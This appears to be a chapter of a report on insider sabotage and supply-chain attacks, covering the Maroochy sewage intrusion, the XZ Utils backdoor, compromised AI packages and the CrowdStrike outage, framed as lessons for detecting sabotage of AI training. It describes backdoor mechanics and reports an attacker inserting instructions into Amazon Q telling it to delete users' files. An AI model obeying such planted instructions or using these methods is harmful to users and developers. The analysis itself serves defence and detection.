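Sohaib represented himself, and on 7 May 2026 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* gives his maximum sentence as 21 years and his original sentencing date as 9 September. The department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, updated in July, lists the next sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for. Sims reported that Muneeb was writing to the court from prison to try to withdraw his plea. The verdict against Sohaib does not depend on that plea, and it establishes a conspiracy that he could take part in even though his own account was closed.

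### How long the code waited

The dates suggest two kinds of saboteur, who need different opportunities.

| Case | Code in place | Insider left | Damage | Time from leaving to damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Before 21 February 1996 | 10 July 1996 | 31 July 1996 | 21 days |
| UBS | By February 2002 | 22 February 2002 | 4 March 2002 | 10 days |
| Fannie Mae | 24 October 2008 | 24 October 2008 | Planned for 31 January 2009 | 99 days |
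| Eaton | By August 2019 | 9 September 2019 (placed on leave) | 9 September 2019 | None |
| Government databases | No planted code | 18 February 2025 | 18 February 2025 | About 6 minutes |

Lloyd, Duronio and Lu prepared their sabotage while they still had authorized access. Closing their accounts on their last day could not have prevented the damage, and in Lu's case it triggered it. Makwana and Muneeb Akhter acted on the day they lost their jobs, so closing their accounts before telling them would very likely have stopped both. Employers can't rely on knowing whether an employee has already prepared sabotage, since Lloyd's lawyers could plausibly argue that he did not expect his dismissal.

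A longer delay before planted code runs puts more distance between the saboteur and the damage, but it also gives colleagues more time to find the code. If they have a probability p of finding it on any given day, the probability that they find it within d days is 1 − (1 − p)^d. If p is 1 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, the risk of discovery is about 10 per cent over ten days and about 63 per cent over 99 days, the length of Makwana's planned wait. By this estimate Makwana chose a poor date, although he was unlucky that a colleague found the code in the first week.

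If anyone had been looking, Lloyd's code would have had about an 80 per cent chance of being discovered in the 161 days between its first test and the deletion. The actual chance at Omega was close to zero, because one man maintained the server and the only colleague known to have objected was worried about where he had put the files. If a second person had regularly read what was on that server, Lloyd would have run a serious risk of being caught during the long wait.

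## The sewage releases at Maroochy Shire, 2000

Most of the logic bombs did their damage all at once, and the victims soon knew something was badly wrong. But in early 2000, a new sewerage control system in Queensland, Australia, developed a long series of small faults. Its engineers spent nearly two months looking for defects before they established that someone was interfering with it.

That person was Vitek Boden, who had supervised the system's installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned on 3 December 1999 after about two years on the project. He then applied for a job with the local council, which turned him down in January 2000. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008), which closely follows the court record, concludes that he wanted revenge on both organisations.

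Boden never worked for the council, but he probably knew its equipment better than its own technical staff did. He also had a control device and a two-way radio that belonged to Hunter Watertech, and a copy of the program its engineers used to configure the pumping stations. This made him an insider who had kept his access after leaving the company. The equipment and the program were all he needed, so the council had no account it could close to keep him out.

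### Why the pumping stations obeyed

Sewer systems need pumps wherever sewage can't flow downhill. Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people, had 142 pumping stations. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system lets a few people in a control room run that many sites. A small computer at each station reports the pumps' status, raises an alarm if something goes wrong, and starts or stops them on instruction. If a pump stops and no alarm reaches the control room, sewage builds up without the operators noticing.

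At Maroochy these messages travelled over a private radio network. Each carried a number identifying the station it came from, and the equipment accepted that number without checking who had sent the message. Anyone with the right radio, device and program could pose as a station. Abrams and Weiss found that neither the council nor the contractor had any cyber security policy. The private network and its specialised equipment probably kept strangers out, but they offered no protection against someone who had helped to install them. The designers may have thought they were secure enough.

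Abrams and Weiss recommend that such a system authenticate each device, so that it must prove its identity before others accept its messages. If the proof had depended on a secret key, the council could have changed the key when the contractor's staff left.

### Two months of suspected defects

*Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction of the case by the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, dates the first unusual faults to late January. Until then the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day. Then pumps ran continuously or shut off unexpectedly, stations lost contact with the control room, and some alarms went off for no reason while others failed to report.

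In Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, Mark Tripcony, operations coordinator at the council's water service, recalled that staff first suspected a neighbouring control system or poorly implemented software. Hunter Watertech returned, reinstalled the software, checked the system thoroughly and found it working properly. Operators inspected pipes and valves and found nothing wrong, but the faults continued.

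It was reasonable for the engineers to suspect defects first, since new control systems often have them and few have saboteurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they initially gave sabotage a 1 per cent chance. Evidence ten times as likely under sabotage as under an ordinary defect would raise this to about 9 per cent. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would raise it to about 50 per cent, and a third to about 91 per cent. Another month of similar faults would not have settled the question, because a badly installed system also produces many faults. The engineers needed evidence that a defect would be unlikely to produce.

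The failed reinstallation was the first such evidence, but it was weak because a flaw in the software's design would also survive reinstallation. The changes to the settings were stronger evidence. Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the water and sewage systems at the time, observed that after the reinstallation the settings kept changing in ways the system could not have managed automatically. Tripcony described a night when an engineer was changing the configuration of pumping stations at around 11 p.m. and saw someone change it back. Computerwoche reported that this went on for about half an hour and convinced the staff that they had an intruder.

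Hunter Watertech gave the investigation to an employee named Yager, who recorded the traffic on the radio network. The disruptive messages seemed to come from station 14, but when he went there he found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed the station's number to 3, so that no station 14 existed and any further message from it had to be false. The messages kept coming, which ruled out a fault at the station itself.

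On 16 March Yager briefly got his program to exclude the false messages. The intruder then shut him out of the network for a short time and began using the number 1 instead. A faulty device might send a wrong number, but it is very unlikely to switch to a new one just after an engineer has blocked the old one. Idaho National Laboratory treats this change as the point at which both organisations understood that someone was attacking the system. The change at Maroochy was on record, whereas only anonymous allegations suggest that the person responsible at ByteDance also adjusted his interference as colleagues tried to trace it.

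### What better records would have changed

For about the first 20 days, engineers saw little from the system beyond simple messages such as "pump running" or "tank full". In early February, Hunter Watertech installed a program to record control messages and radio traffic. It took another 37 days to confirm that a person was responsible, and the arrest came 38 days after that.

If recording of the radio traffic had begun with the first fault and everything else had taken as long as it did, the engineers would have reached their conclusion around 25 February instead of 16 March, and the police would have arrested Boden around 3 April. That is still about a week after the main sewage overflow on 26 March. This estimate is crude, since Boden might have behaved differently and better records might have shortened the later stages. But it suggests that earlier recording alone would not have prevented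 the spill.

Stringfellow recommended that such systems record every command and every access to a device. The trial showed that engineers also need a record of what their own staff were doing. Boden's lawyers pointed to three sets of identical messages sent on one day from three different numbers. The prosecution blamed Boden for only one set, so the defence argued that malfunctions or council employees might have caused the others, and perhaps also the messages in the charges. Hunter Watertech's former project engineer thought people trying to repair the damage had sent the other two sets, and Yager attributed them to maintenance staff.

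Their explanation is convincing, but it also means a repair could look much like an attack in the log. If maintenance staff had noted the time and purpose of each change, an engineer could have set those messages aside in minutes and focused on commands that nobody admitted sending.

If Hunter Watertech had taken an inventory when Boden resigned, it might have helped sooner than any log, because it could have shown that a control device and radio were missing before the first fault. Idaho National Laboratory lists the missing equipment among the clues that were easiest to notice before the investigation began. Knowing that the control device was missing would at least have given the investigators a reason to consider a former employee.

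### The overflow, the arrest and the verdict

The engineers knew that a person was responsible but had no way to keep him out. The faults grew worse, and the central computer could no longer control the stations properly. The council sent workers to run the affected pumps by hand, but they could not keep up. On 26 March a pumping station in the suburb of Pacific Paradise failed and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. The sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain and creek, reached a tidal canal and the grounds of a hotel, and killed marine life.

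Both detailed reconstructions give the lower figure, although some press reports give "millions of litres". The district treated an average of 35 million litres a day, so the spill equalled about half an hour's flow. It did so much harm because it all escaped in one neighbourhood.

The clean-up cost about A$13,000, according to Computerwoche's *Conference tackles critical infrastructure issues* (2006). Idaho National Laboratory puts the council's total costs at A$176,000, including repairs, monitoring and extra security, and Hunter Watertech's at more than A$500,000. If these figures are right, the clean-up accounted for about 2 per cent of the combined costs. Most of the rest presumably went on finding the cause, repairing the system and guarding it.

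On the evening of 23 April the intruder disabled alarms at four stations. Police stopped Boden's car at around 10 p.m. and found a laptop, a radio tuned to the council's network, and a control device set to the number the intruder had used that night. Abrams and Weiss call the arrest a coincidence that followed a traffic violation, but they also write in their summary of the trial that he was already under suspicion and surveillance. Tripcony said private investigators had watched the roads for his car and alerted the police. Tripcony's account fits the trial evidence better, although it places the last intrusion at about 6.30 in the morning.

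Boden told the police that everything in the car was his and that he used the computer for study, letters and his family's business. But the laptop's startup and shutdown times matched the attacks in Yager's log. It had taken weeks of logging to establish that a person was responsible, and the log then helped to identify Boden.

In October 2001 a court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. The jury had found him guilty on 30 counts, most of them for using a restricted computer without consent and with intent to cause damage, along with one of causing serious environmental harm and two of stealing. He won part of his appeal in May 2002, according to the case history published by Queensland Judgments, although Abrams and Weiss's timeline describes the appeal as rejected. The appeal court set aside six of the computer convictions but left the sentence unchanged. The appeal partly concerned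 whether the evidence allowed the jury to reach its verdicts, so the court apparently found the evidence on those six counts too weak. The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in 2003.

Also, no court decided who caused the earliest faults, which occurred in January. According to Abrams and Weiss, the jury convicted Boden of acts from about 28 February, the day someone reloaded most of the laptop's software. Boden is the most likely culprit for the January faults, because they multiplied soon after the council rejected him, but some may have been the installation defects that the engineers first suspected.

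It is also unclear how quickly the trouble ended. According to evidence at trial, the problems associated with the attack stopped when Boden was arrested, but Idaho National Laboratory says the number of faults did not return to normal until October. It attributes this to the interference having compounded other problems in the system, which then took months to clear. Some of the remaining faults may also have had ordinary causes that nobody investigated while everyone was looking for an intruder.

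### How far the comparison with AI development holds

Like the engineers at Maroochy, a team training a new AI model has good reason to suspect an ordinary defect first. This helps a saboteur because colleagues will come up with innocent explanations themselves, so the sabotage does not have to imitate any particular defect.

If a machine learning training job behaves oddly, the team could try a rough equivalent of Yager's renumbering test. They would rerun the job on machines that few people can access, using a protected copy of the code that only one trusted engineer can change, and see whether the trouble disappears. The result would be less conclusive than a message from a station that does not exist, because the team may need several runs to rule out chance. To tell sabotage from a colleague's mistake, they would still need evidence like Yager's on 16 March, when the interference changed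 in response to a countermeasure.

AI developers could also test how well they detect interference before they have a real case. For the Queensland Audit Office's *Report 19* (2016–17), on the security of water control systems, auditors exploited weaknesses in the systems and assessed whether the operators could detect a breach and recover from it. An AI company could have an authorised engineer introduce a harmless fault into a research project and measure how long the team takes to find it. This would test whether colleagues notice someone tampering with their work, whereas the experiments on planted behaviour mostly test whether an auditor can find something in a finished model.

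An AI company that gives every engineer a separate account should find a culprit more easily than investigators did at Maroochy, because it can at least see whose credentials made a change. The radio messages there identified a station but not a person, so they had to search for a car within a radius of about 40 kilometres.

The Maroochy case is a poor guide to how people would notice sabotage in machine learning research. A worker who distrusts the control room's screen can drive to a pump and see whether it is running. The engineers also knew how many faults a day were normal. A research team often has neither a standard for how a new model should perform nor such a direct way to check it. Even if Hunter Watertech had recorded no radio messages, the residents of Pacific Paradise would have reported sewage in the creek. A team that gives up on a sabotaged training method because it looks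 mediocre has no similar prompt to look for the cause.

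## XZ Utils and the trusted maintainers of shared software

The council at Maroochy Shire knew which contractor had installed its control system and could have asked for a list of the staff who worked on it. An AI developer would struggle to make such a list for its own software, because other companies and unpaid volunteers wrote most of the code it runs, and many of them can still change that code.

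### Why a stranger can be an insider

An engineer who trains a model may write only a few thousand lines of code. That code uses PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training models, which relies on other libraries for arithmetic, file handling and communication between processors. This software usually runs on a Linux distribution, a collection of thousands of packages that a group such as Debian or Fedora assembles and tests. Python programmers get most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. Installing a package also installs whatever it depends on, so one command can install dozens of packages the engineer has never heard of. Unless the engineer has fixed the version numbers, the installer usually picks the newest compatible release.

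A package's maintainers approve changes to it and publish its releases. Once a user installs a release, the maintainers' code runs with that user's permissions, so it can alter any training data or checkpoints that the user can. A maintainer is therefore an insider to every user of the package, even though the users didn't hire the maintainer and can't dismiss them. CISA's definition of an insider includes vendors, but a company chooses its vendors and signs contracts with them, whereas open-source licences usually rule out any liability for damage.

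A supply chain attack is tampering with software before it reaches its users. The Intercept (2024) applies the term to attacks by outsiders who break into a developer's system and by malicious insiders with legitimate access. The XZ Utils attacker was a stranger who spent more than two years becoming an insider.

### How "Jia Tan" earned release rights

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and many Linux developers adopted it. He maintained the tools as an unpaid hobby.

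*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened from public emails and code changes. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first small contribution on 29 October 2021. More followed, and the early ones still look harmless. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that one of Tan's changes was taking too long to be accepted, although Lasse Collin, the project's maintainer, had accepted four others. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan might have a bigger role in future.

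The complaints became harsher. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Ens replied with sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, so Kumar and Ens were probably false identities created to pressure Collin. Collin might have shared the project with Tan anyway, because he had too little time and Tan was doing useful work.

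By the end of 2022 Tan could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 Tan published their first release, nearly 17 months after their first contribution. The Intercept noted that, as a co-maintainer, Tan no longer needed anyone's approval to add code. Tan's code was good, but Collin had only that and Tan's emails to go on, whereas an employer can at least check a new engineer's identity.

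### The published source and the release files

Tan waited another 11 months before adding the backdoor. It would have let the attacker run commands on a server through SSH without logging in. SSH is the program administrators use to log in to machines remotely. The backdoor worked only for the holder of a secret key, much like the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs.

The XZ Utils backdoor was split between the public source repository, which anyone could read, and the release archives that the maintainer prepares. The distributions Tan was targeting built the software from these archives, which normally contain some extra generated files, rather than directly from the repository. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the software developer Andres Freund (2024) reported that one portion of the backdoor existed only in the archives. An altered build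 script there activated the bulk of the backdoor, which was disguised among test files in the repository and did nothing by itself.

Someone who read only the repository would therefore have missed the script that made the test files dangerous. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the script, but not immediately that it was malicious, because many legitimate scripts also appear only in the archive.

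Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified SSH to work with systemd, a program that starts and supervises services, and systemd's library loaded the one from XZ Utils. SSH does not otherwise use XZ Utils. This is an example of what Perrow called interactive complexity, since few administrators would have expected a compression tool to affect who can log in. Relying on this indirect link also made the attack fragile. On 29 February 2024, five days after Tan released the first backdoored version, a developer proposed removing the link between systemd and XZ Utils as part of a general cleanup of dependencies. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, and distributions that adopted it would have blocked the attack without knowing about it.

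### Half a second at login

Freund noticed over several weeks that SSH logins on his Debian system were using a lot of processing power. A failed login that had taken 0.299 seconds took 0.807 seconds with the new version of XZ Utils. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first thought someone had compromised Debian's copy of the package, but then found the same code in the official releases. He privately alerted Debian and other distributions on 28 March and told the public the next day.

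Others had seen signs of trouble before he did. Valgrind errors had begun to appear in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Tan gave a misleading public explanation and, on 9 March, published a new release in which the backdoor no longer caused the errors. In effect, people who tested the software in good faith helped the attacker debug the backdoor.

The attacker had spent almost 28 months preparing, and the backdoor lasted 33 days from its release to Freund's first report. Luck played a large part in the discovery. If the backdoor had started up faster, Freund might have had only the memory errors as evidence, and Tan had already dealt with those.

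By then Debian had included the bad versions in its unstable and testing editions, and Fedora had included them in the Fedora 40 beta and in Rawhide, its development edition. Linux Compatible also lists security notices from Kali, Arch and Gentoo. Arch and Gentoo did not connect SSH to systemd's library, so the backdoor could not reach SSH there. Most ordinary servers run stable editions, which had not adopted the new version, but Tan was asking Ubuntu to adopt it on the day Freund raised the alarm. Fedora 40 and a new long-term edition of Ubuntu were both due in April. If the backdoor had gone undiscovered for a few more weeks, it could have reached a very large number of working servers, including machines that train and run AI models.

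### What is not known about the attacker

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group. Many commentators suspected an intelligence service because the operation took so much patience and skill. Their suspicion is reasonable, but patience alone doesn't show which country was responsible, and a well-funded criminal group could also have waited two years for access to so many servers.

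The technical evidence is weak. Programmers' tools stamp each change with the time zone set on their computer. In April 2024 a message archived by Openwall (2024) noted that a few of Tan's changes had a different time zone from the usual one, and suggested that they might show when the serious work on the attack began. Two days later Colomar (2024) called this a red herring and concluded that Tan's own actions were consistently stamped UTC+8. That zone covers China, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, and anyone can set a computer to it.

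Tan could also, in principle, have been an honest contributor whose account someone took over. Freund thought a severe compromise of Tan's system was less likely than Tan's direct involvement, because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. The fake-looking accounts from 2022 also suggest a plan from early on. Another account with no other presence on the internet, "Hans Jansen", contributed code in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, and in March 2024 asked Debian to adopt the latest release. These links make a single long operation the best explanation, but they do not prove that Tan's first contribution was part of it.

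### Maintainers who damaged their own packages

Checking Tan's identity might have stopped the attack, but it would not have stopped Marak Squires, an American programmer who had created the popular JavaScript packages colors and faker and maintained them under his own name for years. Colors adds colour to text on a programmer's screen and had more than 20 million downloads a week. Faker generates made-up names and addresses for testing.

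In 2020 Squires wrote that he would no longer support large companies with free work. In January 2022 he removed the working code from faker and published a version of colors that printed the word "liberty" and streams of garbled characters in an endless loop. The new version of colors broke programs that installed it automatically, including a development tool from Amazon. Removing faker's code was arguably just a refusal to keep providing free work, since earlier versions still existed and he had no obligation to release new ones. The loop in colors was sabotage, because he released it as an ordinary update to people who had not agreed to have their programs broken.

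Two months later, in March 2022, Brandon Nozaki Miller, the maintainer of node-ipc, used his package to protest against Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Node-ipc helps programs exchange messages, and widely used tools for building websites depended on it. For less than a day, its releases contained code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Miller then replaced this with code that left a message about peace on users' computers. The destructive code was partly disguised, unlike the endless loop, but he defended the protest publicly under his own name.

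Both men had earned their users' trust honestly, then used it for a cause that mattered more to them. A company that relied on a maintainer's long record would have been falsely reassured. Developers soon noticed both attacks, because Squires wanted people to see his and overwritten files are hard to miss. A maintainer with the same access who wanted to avoid notice might have done harm for much longer.

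### Compromised packages in AI work

In the main known cases involving AI software, nobody has publicly accused a maintainer. Outsiders either exploited a weakness in how a project publishes its releases or stole the access of someone who could publish them.

| Software | Date | How the attacker got in | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test builds | December 2022 | Published a package with the same name as one of PyTorch's own components | Outsider |
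| Ultralytics | December 2024 | Weakness in the automated release process, then a stolen publishing token | Outsider |
| Amazon Q coding assistant | July 2025 | Access token with too many permissions | Outsider |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | Stolen publishing credentials | Outside criminal group |
| Mistral AI's Python package | May 2026 | Campaign against more than 170 packages | Very likely outsiders |
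| Microsoft's code repositories | June 2026 | Contributor's compromised account | Outsider using a stolen account |
| LiteLLM | October 2026 | Stolen staff tokens | Outsider using stolen accounts |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | November 2026 | Reported hijacking of the package | Probably an outsider |

The PyTorch attack affected people who installed the library's nightly test builds on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. The false component sent some of their files to the attacker, who claimed to be a security researcher and apologised. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. In the Ultralytics attack, malicious versions of the project's popular software for recognising objects in images used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. After the project removed the first two malicious releases, the attacker published two more using a token that still worked.

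The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library that lets programs switch between language models from different companies, shows how one compromised dependency can endanger the software that uses it. The criminal group TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically without specifying a version, in an environment that also held the passwords for publishing releases. The compromised scanner probably exposed those passwords. The malicious releases had no counterpart in the official source repository, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026), so inspecting LiteLLM's public code would not have revealed the problem.

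PyPI blocked the bad versions after about 40 minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm because they disrupted his machine. This was another lucky discovery that depended on the malicious code being badly written. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. Stealing a maintainer's credentials evidently took much less time than earning them, as Tan had done.

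Several of these attacks succeeded because someone had left old credentials working. Trivy's owner, Aqua, discovered an earlier breach on 1 March but did not cancel all its credentials at once. It thought the attacker might have used one that still worked to steal the replacements. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut more than 70 of its own code repositories in June after attackers planted malware aimed at users of AI coding tools. StepSecurity (2026) says the compromised account belonged to a contributor whose credentials the attackers had already used in an attack on PyPI on 19 May. These companies made much the same mistake as Fannie Mae and the contractor that employed the Akhter brothers, except that the account's owner had not left.

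The second attack on LiteLLM is the clearest example. Someone at the project accidentally published a master key on 27 May 2026. The team noticed and marked it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). On 10 October an attacker used it to gain the access of the organisation's owner, and then that of two engineers. LiteLLM had required approval from an account tied to a particular device, but that month it relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker used one engineer's token to trigger the release and the other's to approve it, which worked because the system could check only for two accounts, not for the two people the rule was meant to involve.

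After March, LiteLLM had also planned to let users verify that a release came from the project. That would have been little help in October because, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged, the project's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. The signature correctly identified the source, even though nobody at LiteLLM had intended to make that release.

The October version was downloaded about 49,000 times in the 101 minutes before PyPI blocked it. The package normally had about 23 million downloads a week, or 137,000 an hour, so about 230,000 would be usual over that time. The shortfall suggests that many installations were set to use a specific older version, although the time of day could also explain some of it. Keeping to a specific version does not help with a backdoor that has been present for years, but it gives other people time to discover a new one.

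The evidence that outsiders carried out two of the other attacks is less direct. Aikido Security, a company that looks for malicious packages, discovered the May campaign that hit Mistral's package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The campaign hit more than 170 packages at once, so a rogue employee at Mistral is an unlikely explanation. In November someone released two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, within 33 minutes. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, calls the incident a hijacking, which implies that the publisher lost control of the package.

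Most of these attackers wanted passwords, keys or computing power, and none is known to have altered a model's training. Stealing a password is theft rather than sabotage, but the same access allows either. The later of the two March versions of LiteLLM ran its malicious code whenever Python started, even if the user's program never called LiteLLM, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). On a training cluster, such code could have changed data as easily as it copied passwords. Aikido's researchers said TeamPCP also used software that wiped machines in Iran, an attack similar to Miller's on computers in Russia and Belarus.

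The Amazon case was the closest to sabotage of an AI product. An outsider added instructions to Amazon Q, an assistant for programmers, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version to the public, but said the added code contained a mistake that stopped it from working.

### Thompson's corrupted compiler

A user who distrusts release files can build the software from its public source. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that even this may not be enough. His example was the compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an existing version of the compiler to build the next one.

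Thompson imagined an attacker who alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's source looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the alteration. The attacker therefore adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles its own source. After building this compiler once, the attacker can delete both alterations from the source. Every later compiler built with the corrupted one will be corrupted too, even though the source of both programs looks clean. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however carefully, cannot protect people from tools they have no reason to trust.

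The XZ attack did not go that far, because anyone could read the extra script in the release archive. But Tan was gaining influence over more basic software. On 20 March 2024, eight days before the discovery, Collin proposed listing Tan as a maintainer of compression code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* finds no sign that Collin meant any harm, and describes the proposal as one step closer to the situation Thompson had in mind.

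The computer scientist David A. Wheeler published the best-known reply in 2005 and expanded it in a doctoral dissertation in 2009. His method, diverse double-compiling, tests a suspect compiler C with the help of a second compiler T from a different origin. Let s be C's source code, and let T(s) mean the program that T produces when it translates s. In the simplest case, C is supposed to be what an honest copy of itself would produce from s. The tester then takes three steps:

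1. Build X = T(s). X and C contain different machine code, because T translates in its own way, but X should behave as s prescribes.
2. Build Y = X(s). If C is honest, X and C follow the same rules, so they should produce identical output from the same source.
3. Compare Y with C, bit by bit. If they match, C corresponds to its source. If C contains hidden code that is absent from s, they will differ.

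T can have flaws, as long as it is free of a corruption that would put the same hidden code into X or Y. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. The tester can make this harder by choosing an old or obscure T, or by repeating the test with several Ts. Wheeler showed that the method worked on real compilers, including the widely used GCC, and that it exposed a deliberately corrupted one.

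Diverse double-compiling can detect Thompson's specific attack, but only under strict conditions. The compiler must produce exactly the same output each time it translates the same source, or harmless differences will look like tampering. The computer running the test must also not be compromised. A match shows only that C corresponds to s, so someone still has to read s. The method would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because the compilers were not compromised and correctly translated what the build script gave them. It is also hard to apply to a model that helps to train its successor, since repeating a training run does not normally produce exactly the same weights.

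## How one bad change spreads through dependent systems

Freund found the XZ backdoor before most servers had installed it, but a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike spread before anyone caught it. On 19 July 2024, the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in 78 minutes. The fault was accidental, but the computers would have crashed in the same way if an employee had caused it on purpose, so the incident shows how far a single trusted change can spread.

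### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it, called the sensor, runs inside the Windows kernel and starts early each time the computer boots. An ordinary program that fails usually just closes, but a failure in the kernel stops the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company changes its sensor. The company releases new versions of the code in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out small configuration files that describe new threats. The faulty update was one of these files, which went out far more often and without stages because CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

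The underlying mistake dated from February 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). A new version of the sensor introduced a type of threat description with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor didn't need to look up a value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent a description with a specific value to match in that field. The sensor tried to find a 21st value to compare with it, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

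CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. On average, it reached about 109,000 computers a minute. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines were affected, but the effects were widespread because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. Hospitals postponed operations, emergency call centres had trouble, and banks, factories and ports stopped some of their work.

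The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500 and cost $5.4 billion, according to testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). If the estimate covers only those companies, the worldwide cost was higher. CrowdStrike had 298 of the Fortune 500 as customers in April 2024, so by this count the outage affected fewer than half of those customers. Some of the others had presumably installed the software mainly on Macs or Linux machines, which the file did not harm, or had most of their Windows computers switched off at the time.

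The best independent measurements come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of American hospitals' internet services that were already running to look for ransomware attacks. The scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 per cent. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. An outside scan cannot show whether staff worked around the problem, and a few of these services would have failed that day anyway. But in one of the two kinds of scan, outages rose from an average of six a day to 128, so coincidence can explain only a small part of the disruption.

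### Why withdrawing the update did not repair the computers

Computers that connected after CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 were safe, but the withdrawal did not help those that had already crashed. They had saved the file to disk, and when they restarted, the sensor loaded it again and they crashed before they could download a correction. Tully and colleagues note that someone needed direct access to each computer to repair it, which took some organisations days.

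CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online on 24 July and about 99 per cent on 29 July, when the remaining gap was within normal weekly variation. These percentages seem to include sensors that never crashed, so a larger share of the crashed machines was probably still out of action on 24 July. Near-complete recovery took almost 11 days from release, about 200 times as long as withdrawal.

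In 2007 another security company, Symantec, also crashed its customers' computers with a bad update. According to a statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the company then built a mechanism to automatically return a computer to a working state after an error, started releasing updates in increments, and moved code out of the kernel. Automatic recovery would have mattered most on 19 July after 05:27, because a computer that can undo its own last update doesn't need to wait for a technician.

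When an AI developer withdraws a bad model, customers who use it on the developer's servers, as most do, get the old version back with their next request. But the code, reports and training data that the bad model has produced stay wherever customers have put them. As when CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, the withdrawal protects people who have not yet used the bad version, but everyone else still has to repair the damage.

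### Exposure and the time to repair

The formula for the computing cost of lost training (GPUs × hours × price) has a more general form:

exposure = N × h × t

Here N is the number of systems that depend on the changed part, h is the harm to each system per hour, and t is the number of hours until someone has detected and reversed the damage. The table applies this to the CrowdStrike outage. The average repair time of 24 hours per crashed machine is a guess, and the cost of $26.50 per machine-hour is set to make the total match the $5.4 billion estimate.

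| Situation | Machines | Cost per machine-hour | Hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair takes 24 hours on average | 8.5 million | $26.50 | 24 | $5.4 billion |
| Withdrawal restores every machine at once | 8.5 million | $26.50 | 1.3 at most | $0.3 billion |
| File goes first to 1 per cent of machines, and CrowdStrike stops there | 85,000 | $26.50 | 24 | $54 million |
| Hidden fault that lasts nine months | 8.5 million | $0.10 | 6,570 | $5.6 billion |

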